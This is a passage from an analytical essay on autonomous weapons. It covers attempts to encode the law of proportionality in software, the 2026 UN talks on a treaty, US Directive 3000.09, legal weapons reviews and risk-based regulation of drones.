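If the commander requires an advantage of at least 7, the program selects B. If the minimum is 9, B no longer qualifies, and A has already failed the harm-minimising test. The 2023 version requires an attack to pass every test, so it would recommend no attack. The law is less rigid. As Kwik and colleagues explain, commanders may accept a more harmful option if the less harmful one would give up too much military advantage. The order of the tests is therefore a legal decision as well as a programming one, because the program would select A if it removed options below the commander's minimum before looking for the lowest ratio.

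The scores have an even larger effect. Option C fails the proportionality test with an advantage of 6 but would pass with 8, for the same harm to civilians. The threshold p sets how much civilian harm a unit of military advantage can justify, much as the loss penalty sets how many missions an aircraft is worth. Expected values also hide the worst outcomes, since an expected harm of 4 could mean a certain harm of 4 or a one-in-ten chance of 40.

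Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that scoring advantage and harm is the hardest part, and they assume that the module for recognising lawful targets already works. They suggest that people could score many possible outcomes and a program could learn to imitate them. But they also point out that reasonable commanders, who would all prefer five civilian deaths to ten, might disagree about bombing an enemy command meeting in a hotel full of civilians. The law allows a range of reasonable answers, but the program needs one number for each outcome. Neither paper tests the complete system. Zurek and colleagues say that the commander remains responsible for the attack.

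### What 100% accuracy on 54 cases means

*Q-Learning Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (Maathuis, 2026) applies reinforcement learning directly to the proportionality judgement. For each possible attack, it classes civilian injury, civilian deaths and military advantage as low, medium or high, and damage to civilian objects as present or absent. This gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 cases.

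An expert's rules had already labelled each case proportionate or disproportionate. In training, the program drew a case at random and chose one of the two labels. It received +10 if its answer matched the expert's and −10 if it didn't. After 1,000 training episodes, it gave the expert's answer in all 54 cases.

The program's accuracy was 100%, but Maathuis tested it on the same 54 cases it had trained on. The result shows only that the program could reproduce the expert's table, which a computer could also do by storing the table. The program would have had no basis for judging a new case, because it learns two values for each case, one per label, and both start at zero and stay there unless it trains on that case.

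Reinforcement learning is useful for flying because a drone's moves affect the situations it meets later. In this task, the next case is random whatever label the program chooses, so the discount factor of 0.9 does not change which label is better.

Someone has to make the hardest parts of the judgement before the program starts, by predicting how many people an attack would injure and deciding whether that counts as low, medium or high. Damage to civilian objects has only two values, so a broken fence and a destroyed hospital get the same value.

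In a second version, civilian injury also included psychological harm, and the number of disproportionate cases rose from 20 to 22. The program again matched the expert in all 54 cases. Because it can learn either table, its accuracy does not help decide whether psychological harm should count.

Maathuis repeated the exercise with two other learning methods in *Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations Based on SARSA and PPO Models*. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts a policy directly in small steps, also reached 100%. Sarsa reached about 44% in the first version and 41% in the second. Labelling every case proportionate would have scored 63% in the first version, because 34 of its 54 cases are proportionate.

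Maathuis attributes the poor result to how Sarsa updates its estimates and to too little exploration, but the reported figures conflict. At 44% accuracy, the average reward should be −1.2 per decision, yet Sarsa's reward settled at about +48 per training episode. The two figures can't both be right if training and testing used the same cases and scoring. Sarsa should be able to learn a table this simple, so an error in the program or the test is a more likely explanation than a weakness in Sarsa. Maathuis acknowledges possible overfitting, where a program learns its training cases but not how to handle others, and leaves the handling of uncertain information to future work.

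A better test would use new cases, with several commanders and lawyers judging each one separately. Researchers could then compare how often the program disagreed with the experts and how often the experts disagreed with one another.

Even if a program passed such a test, the system would have to lock the weapon whenever the program rejected an attack. If a rejection only added a penalty to the reward function, other rewards could outweigh it.

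### Whether people can delegate the judgement

One side argues that proportionality requires weighing civilian lives against military advantage, which are unlike things, in circumstances no formula can anticipate. Bruun and colleagues report that several states and the ICRC take this view of the three duties. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* describes a similar tension between the law, which is indeterminate, and AI, which needs clear parameters.

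The attempts to encode the law fit this argument. Zurek and colleagues need a person to score the outcomes or label training data, and Maathuis starts from an expert's verdicts. But software could still help with parts of the judgement. Zurek and colleagues note that armed forces already use it to estimate civilian harm before some planned attacks. The argument is stronger against using software to decide how much harm is excessive.

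Bruun and colleagues also found disagreement about whether the obstacle is technical or legal. Better sensors could remove a technical obstacle but not a legal one, and some of the precautions in Article 57 are addressed explicitly to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The United States and the United Kingdom argue that the three duties don't rule out heavy reliance on autonomous functions, as long as the decisions reflect human agency and people remain accountable. They say a person can make the judgement well before the weapon strikes if the technology and circumstances allow.

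How far in advance the judgement can be made depends on how quickly the situation changes. If the chance of a change is 1% per minute, as in the radio-link example, an approval has a 45% chance of being out of date after an hour. Over empty sea, the chance might stay close to zero for hours. An early judgement can therefore be reasonable in some places, mostly those to which the ICRC would confine autonomous weapons anyway.

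*Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) argues against autonomous weapons even if they follow the rules of war better than people do. This objection doesn't depend on how well the weapons perform, so no accuracy test could settle it.

By contrast, Arkin argues that machines might follow the laws of war at least as well as soldiers, who often break them. If so, fewer civilians would die. A robot also has no life to protect, so it could wait for better information when a frightened soldier might shoot.

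None of these encoding projects compares its software with soldiers under stress, so they provide no evidence that the software would be more careful. The argument about self-protection also weakens if the robot is a drone trained to survive, because its reward function can make it act hastily, much as fear can make a soldier act hastily. In the earlier example, an exposure penalty was enough to make the drone skip a second look at the target.

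A more modest version of Arkin's idea, in which software could block an attack but not approve one, is easier to defend. Most or all of the experts at the workshop that informed Bruun and colleagues' report took a similar view of the rule on doubt. They accepted that a program might detect doubt about whether a target is civilian, but wanted it as an extra safeguard rather than a replacement for human judgement.

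An extra safeguard might not reduce civilian harm if people come to rely on it. Suppose pilots review 100 proposed attacks, of which ten are unlawful, and stop seven of the ten. A software check that catches half of what they miss would reduce unlawful attacks from three to an average of 1.5. But if the pilots pay less attention because of the software and stop only four, they would miss six, and an average of three would still go ahead, as many as without the software. Researchers could measure this effect by giving pilots the same simulated cases with and without the software, at the workload they would have in flight.

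## What states, armed forces and campaigners ask of such systems

The existing law of war applies to autonomous weapons, but no treaty deals specifically with them. States have discussed such a treaty mainly within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as booby traps and incendiary weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a proposal.

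### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 and agreed to "elaborate" a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028. They did not commit to making it binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). In a statement reprinted in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026), the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the talks, called the outcome a significant step forward. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

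Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. By the middle of the conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Russia and the United States resisted, and CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also names Israel as an opponent. In March, a Reuters story in ThePrint reported that Russia and the United States argued existing law is sufficient.

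Other counts differ because they measure different kinds of support. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) lists 130 states that have at some point supported a binding instrument, but only 76 that wanted to negotiate from the draft text prepared for the conference. Support was also weaker among the 26 states that spoke most often at the experts' session in March, of which 13 supported a binding instrument, eight did not and five had not declared a position.

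Ten days before the conference, the German parliament's research service judged that American and Russian opposition made a binding protocol unlikely (Deutscher Bundestag, *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme*, 2026). Supporters could negotiate outside the convention, as states did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. But Russia and the United States never joined that treaty, and five European members have since left it, citing the threat from Russia.

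Developers are therefore unlikely to face a new binding treaty before 2028. But military aircraft often take longer than that to develop, so a project that starts now could enter service under rules that states have not yet written. The draft text is the best available guide to what those rules might contain.

### Which systems the definition covers

A group of government experts prepared the draft over three years and adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The definition covers weapons and other technology that, "operating together", can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by the operator. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that the new, looser wording could cover parts of a network that are not weapons themselves.

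Fu and Yang's unarmed drone might then fall within the definition on some missions. If it sends target positions straight to an armed drone that attacks without a human decision, the two together could form an autonomous weapon system, with the route policy as one of its components. The drone falls outside the definition when it only brings photographs back to people who decide what to do with them.

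According to a machine-generated United Nations transcript, the group's chair said on the day it adopted the report that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers intended. A drone with software that can choose and attack targets may therefore count even if its designers expect people to approve every attack. A developer who wants to stay outside the definition would be safer leaving that ability out than switching it off.

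The chair also distinguished a specific group of targets that people have picked from a class of targets from which the system chooses. If a commander has looked at three trucks at a junction and orders an attack on those three, the commander has chosen the targets. If the order is to attack any military truck in the valley, the software chooses them, and the system falls within the definition.

### The wording on human judgement and control

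GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December draft, calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists measures to achieve it. The group reworded parts of the draft before September, so the table shows what negotiators were considering, not the agreed text.

| Measure in the December 2025 draft | What it would require of a team training a penetration policy |
|---|---|
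| A human assesses the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command | Tell commanders which routes and arrival times the policy might choose, before they authorise a flight |
| The people responsible can anticipate and control the effects, including by limiting target types, duration, area and the number of engagements | Enforce a geofence, a timer and a strike counter outside the policy |
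| The system can't significantly change its mission parameters without a human, including through real-time learning | Stop training before take-off, and store the destination and limits where the policy can't change them |
| People can deactivate the system in time, "and/or" it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself | Provide a recall that works whatever the reward, or a way to end the flight without one |
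| Testing includes realistic simulations of operational environments | Add wind, sensor errors, deception, civilians and opponents that adapt |

Because of the "and/or" in the fourth measure, a drone that has lost its radio link and cannot be recalled would still satisfy the measure if it disabled itself after a set time. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted the final text to keep the ability to deactivate the weapon and the rule that only a human can change its targets and mission parameters.

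It is less clear whether the route, which a penetration policy changes constantly, counts as a mission parameter. Türkiye put on record its understanding that the text permits autonomous navigation and self-protection within limits that a person has authorised. On that reading, if a commander approves an area and a half-hour window for arrival, the policy could choose any route and arrival time within them. The commander could control the effects only by choosing a window in which every arrival time was acceptable.

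The draft sets no maximum area or duration, as the ICRC pointed out during the final session, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The ICRC argued that the measures were already so general that states should treat all of them as a minimum. Canada disagreed that the measures were cumulative obligations. Bangladesh warned that phrases such as "can limit" could make safeguards optional.

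A developer would have to derive numerical limits from the effects a commander will accept. In the earlier example, one civilian vehicle matching the target profile appears each hour in every 50 square kilometres. If the commander accepts an average of 0.01 such vehicles per mission, area multiplied by time must not exceed half a square kilometre-hour. The weapon could be active over one square kilometre for 30 minutes, or over ten for three minutes. The draft gives no basis for choosing 0.01 instead of 0.1, which would allow ten times as much area or time.

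By the final session, the draft text no longer mentioned the number of engagements and no longer limited targets to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC asked for both to be restored. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it also objected that the draft did not ban autonomous weapons aimed at people, but it considered the text strong enough to begin negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged the adopted report similarly.

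Predictability was also in dispute. The December draft dropped an earlier call for effects that are "predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible. In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked for that call to be restored. According to the ICRC, the July draft included the four requirements again and applied them to how the weapon operates. A neural-network policy can be reliable in tests, and traceable if its developers record every version, yet still be hard to explain. In another United Nations transcript, one delegation suggests that a system must be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement. Commanders might then need a reliable account of where the drone will fly, but not of how each number in the network contributes to the route.

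### How much control states think is enough

States that say they want human control can mean different things by it. Israel objected to the phrase "human judgment and control" because some readers might think it requires continuous control over a weapon in use. It argued that people can exercise judgement through a system's design, its operating limits, the mission plan and the decision to activate it. The United Kingdom likewise treated human mechanisms as only one kind of control, although it considered human judgement essential for applying the law.

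On this view, people could exercise judgement partly by designing the reward function. But the engineer who sets the loss penalty may be trying to make training work and may know nothing about the eventual mission. If a state relies on design decisions as evidence of human judgement, it should be able to show who made them, what those people expected the drone to do as a result, and whether the commander knew this.

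Singapore opposed a proposal that people should be able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. It cited air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds, too soon for a person to intervene usefully. This is a good reason not to require a separate human decision for every interception, but it applies less well to a penetration mission. An attacking drone may fly for many minutes before it reaches its goal, and its commander can often choose when to send it.

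In the ICRC's view, people must control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a particular attack, but it agreed that the law doesn't necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. A drone could therefore fly part of its route without a radio link, provided someone could still anticipate and limit what it would do on arrival.

### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012 and issued the current version, Directive 3000.09, in 2023. The directive requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every attack, and what counts as appropriate depends on the weapon and how a commander uses it.

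Its testing requirements are more specific. Developers must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against opponents that adapt and take countermeasures. If the weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request further instructions from the operator. Tests against the five patrol drones in Fu and Yang's simulator would not meet the requirement on adaptive opponents, because those drones follow a fixed rule.

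If machine learning changes how a weapon operates, testers have to check again that it is safe and works as intended. A team that retrained its policy every night could automate much of the repeat testing in a simulator, but would need evidence that the simulator still predicted how the new version would fly.

Some weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need.

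Weapons are exempt from these senior reviews if an operator selects the targets and the weapon has no mode designed to select and engage targets itself. A drone wingman that flies a learned route but leaves each target decision to a human could qualify. It would still have to meet the directive's design and testing requirements, and a software update that let it select targets would require senior review unless another exemption applied.

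The directive is departmental policy, so the Pentagon can revise it without new legislation. A 2023 statute requires the department to notify Congress of any change within 30 days. The directive's definitions were still disputed in 2026, when Tan argued against overhauling them. A developer should confirm which version is in force before designing a test programme around the 2023 text.

### What a legal reviewer could learn from the reward

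Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The duty applies when the state studies, develops, acquires or adopts the weapon, so reviewers can begin while engineers are still choosing the reward terms. The United States and Türkiye are not parties to the protocol, but the United States reviews new weapons under its own policy.

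The review covers the weapon and how the state's forces are expected to use it, but doesn't replace the judgement about each attack. A reward function with no term for civilians doesn't make a weapon unlawful, because a separate lock may protect them. That lock then has to work even when the policy would score higher by attacking. The table lists the records that would help the reviewer.

| Record | What a reviewer could learn | What it leaves open |
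|---|---|---|
| Reward function | Which outcomes training favours and which harms it ignores | Whether separate limits prevent those harms |
| Weights and their history | How much risk to the aircraft a completed mission justifies, and why the team changed that | What the policy learned |
| Filter log | How often the policy issued a command that would break a limit | Whether the filter would work with a wrong position or model |
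| Test log | How often a particular version was lost, crossed a boundary or ignored a recall | How it would behave in conditions absent from the tests |

The history of the weights can be more informative than their final values. Suppose the drone in the three-choice example stayed at home with a loss penalty of 5,000, so its developers lowered the penalty to 100. The drone then flew, but took the direct route and arrived while 40 people were still beside the target. At a penalty of 130, it would have taken the detour and arrived after they had left. By choosing 100, the developers also chose the time of the strike, though they may have thought they were only fixing a training problem.

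A reviewer should also ask for the test logs of policies that the team discarded. Suppose a team trains 20 policies, each of which leaves the permitted area on 1% of flights, and tests each one 100 times. By chance, about seven will never leave the area during testing. If the team selects one of those seven and submits only its log, that policy appears better than the rest even though it is just as likely to leave the area. Testing the selected policy on new flights would correct this.

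The December draft calls for a review of modifications that affect how a weapon chooses targets or that significantly change its anticipated effects. Retraining a route policy could qualify, since a new route may bring the drone to the target at a different time. According to EJIL: Talk!, even a networked component that isn't a weapon might need review because it could contribute to an autonomous attack.

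Other states would probably see little of this evidence. The December draft only encourages states to exchange review practices voluntarily, and it allows for national security and commercial secrecy. Türkiye said that, in its understanding, the final report doesn't require anyone to share source code or training data. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) called for the section on reviews and testing to become part of a binding instrument, but even a binding duty to conduct reviews would not necessarily let outsiders check them.

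### Pilots' lives and the decision to use force

The simplest argument for uncrewed aircraft is that losing one doesn't kill a pilot. If 2% of flights into defended airspace end in a loss, 100 flights with two-person crews would lose, on average, two aircraft carrying four people. According to the German research service, supporters also expect autonomous weapons to be more precise, react faster and reduce human error. If they are right, civilians would benefit too.

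Protecting pilots is a reason to remove them from the aircraft, but not to remove people from the decision to attack. A drone that is piloted remotely, or that flies itself but needs human approval to fire, protects the crew just as well. Autonomy in choosing targets needs a separate justification, such as speed or the lack of a radio link.

Removing the crew can also make a government more willing to use force. Suppose it values a mission at 10, an aircraft at 50 and a pilot's life at 1,000, and the chance of losing the aircraft and anyone on board is 2%. With a pilot, the expected value is 10 − 0.02 × 1,050, or −11, so the government doesn't order the mission. Without one, it is 10 − 0.02 × 50, or 9, so it does. If uncrewed aircraft caused half as many civilian deaths per mission but the government flew five times as many missions, total civilian deaths would be two and a half times as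 high.

Supporters can answer that a lower threshold for using force is sometimes good, for example when a government would otherwise leave civilians undefended for fear of losing pilots. They can also point out that cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones already let governments attack without risking aircrew. Autonomy could still lower the threshold further, because the number of missions would no longer depend on how many trained operators and radio links a force had.

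### Jamming, rivals and escalation

Jamming gives armed forces a practical reason to want autonomy, but mainly for flying to targets that a person has already picked. A mobile target that nobody can identify before the link fails is a harder case. Requiring a human decision in that case means giving up some attacks, which an army under invasion may find unacceptable.

Competition makes restraint harder for states to accept. Two rivals might both prefer that neither let software choose targets. But if each also fears being the only one to hold back, each will build weapons that do so, whatever it expects the other to do. Supporters of a treaty see this as the reason to have one, because mutual limits could leave both sides better off. Inspectors can count missiles, but compliance with these limits would be hard to check because a software update could remove a drone's need for human permission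 without visibly changing the aircraft.

Rules can be useful even when compliance can't be fully verified. A state might comply because its own lawyers and officers insist on it, or because it wants allies to trust its weapons. But a government that expects its rival to cheat will probably demand stronger evidence than a promise about software, and the secrecy around training data makes that evidence hard to provide.

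Autonomous weapons could also start or widen a conflict before leaders have time to react. One danger is that a drone on a penetration mission crosses a border without authorisation. If each flight has a 1% chance of entering another country's airspace, 100 independent flights have a 63% chance of at least one incursion. An air-defence system might respond automatically, and the other side might treat the response as an attack. A safety filter at the border reduces this risk, and requiring people to approve any retaliation gives leaders time to find out what happened.

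Uncrewed aircraft can also reduce the pressure to retaliate. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a strike, saying that an estimated 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The case supports taking pilots out of danger, though a person still decided to hold back.

### Accountability and dignity

Panama argued at the final session that human control is needed to establish who is legally responsible when the use of an autonomous weapon violates the law. With a learned policy, responsibility can be spread across many people. One engineer chooses the reward weights, another builds the simulator, a tester accepts the results and a commander orders the mission. Each may act reasonably on what they know, yet their combined decisions can lead to an unlawful strike.

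The December draft states that responsibility can't be transferred to machines and that states must ensure individual accountability. That doesn't guarantee that anyone will be punished, because a war-crimes conviction generally requires proof of a guilty state of mind, and a prosecutor may find no one who intended or foresaw the strike. The state could still owe compensation. Version records, signed decisions on the weights and logs of testers' warnings would help investigators distinguish an unforeseeable failure from one that followed an ignored warning.

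The argument from dignity would apply even if accountability were perfect. The argument is that a decision to kill should involve someone who understands what a human life is, and that a person shouldn't die merely because sensor readings matched a profile. Critics often reply that an artillery shell doesn't understand life either, and that victims gain nothing from a human decision if more of them die as a result. Defenders answer that a person chose where to aim the shell. The disagreement is about the choice to kill, so it hardly affects a learned policy that only steers the drone, but it matters a great deal once the software also selects human targets.

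### Regulating by acceptable risk

Regulators could assess each weapon's risks instead of deciding whether autonomy is acceptable in general. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues adapt a method from climate policy that examines four factors: the source of danger, the people and things within reach, how vulnerable they are, and the measures that reduce the harm. The paper lists poorly specified reward functions among the sources of danger, and geofencing, remote deactivation and time limits among the protective measures.

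The size of the risk depends on the likelihood and severity of harm. Blanchard and colleagues also consider how good the evidence is. Two drones might each have an estimated 1% chance of leaving the permitted area, one based on 100 test flights and the other on 10,000. The first drone's true rate could be several times higher than 1%, so a regulator could reasonably impose stricter limits on it.

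Blanchard and colleagues argue that predictability is a matter of degree, and that a highly unpredictable system could be acceptable under some conditions if it could do almost no harm. This differs from the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable systems. A policy that learns its own routes might be acceptable over empty sea but not over a city. A developer would then need approval for each combination of policy, payload and place, instead of a single approval for the aircraft.

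Regulators would still need to know how much risk is acceptable, a level Blanchard and colleagues call risk appetite. In this invented comparison, autonomous drones replace crewed aircraft on 100 missions.

| Deaths per 100 missions | Crewed aircraft | Autonomous drones |
|---|---|---|
| Aircrew | 2 | 0 |
| Civilians near the target | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 3 | 2 |

Total deaths fall by a third, and the country that sends the drones no longer loses any aircrew, but the risk to civilians doubles. If regulators count every death equally, the drones are an improvement, but a limit based on civilian deaths could rule them out. The law of war doesn't simply add the two groups' deaths together, because it gives civilians protections that aircrew on a combat mission don't have.

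Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge that no global community exists to settle such a question, and that defining one would be harder than setting risk limits within a single country. They propose letting a legitimate forum of the groups concerned decide. But people living near possible targets would want a say in that forum, and the states developing the weapons would have to accept limits based partly on those people's answers.
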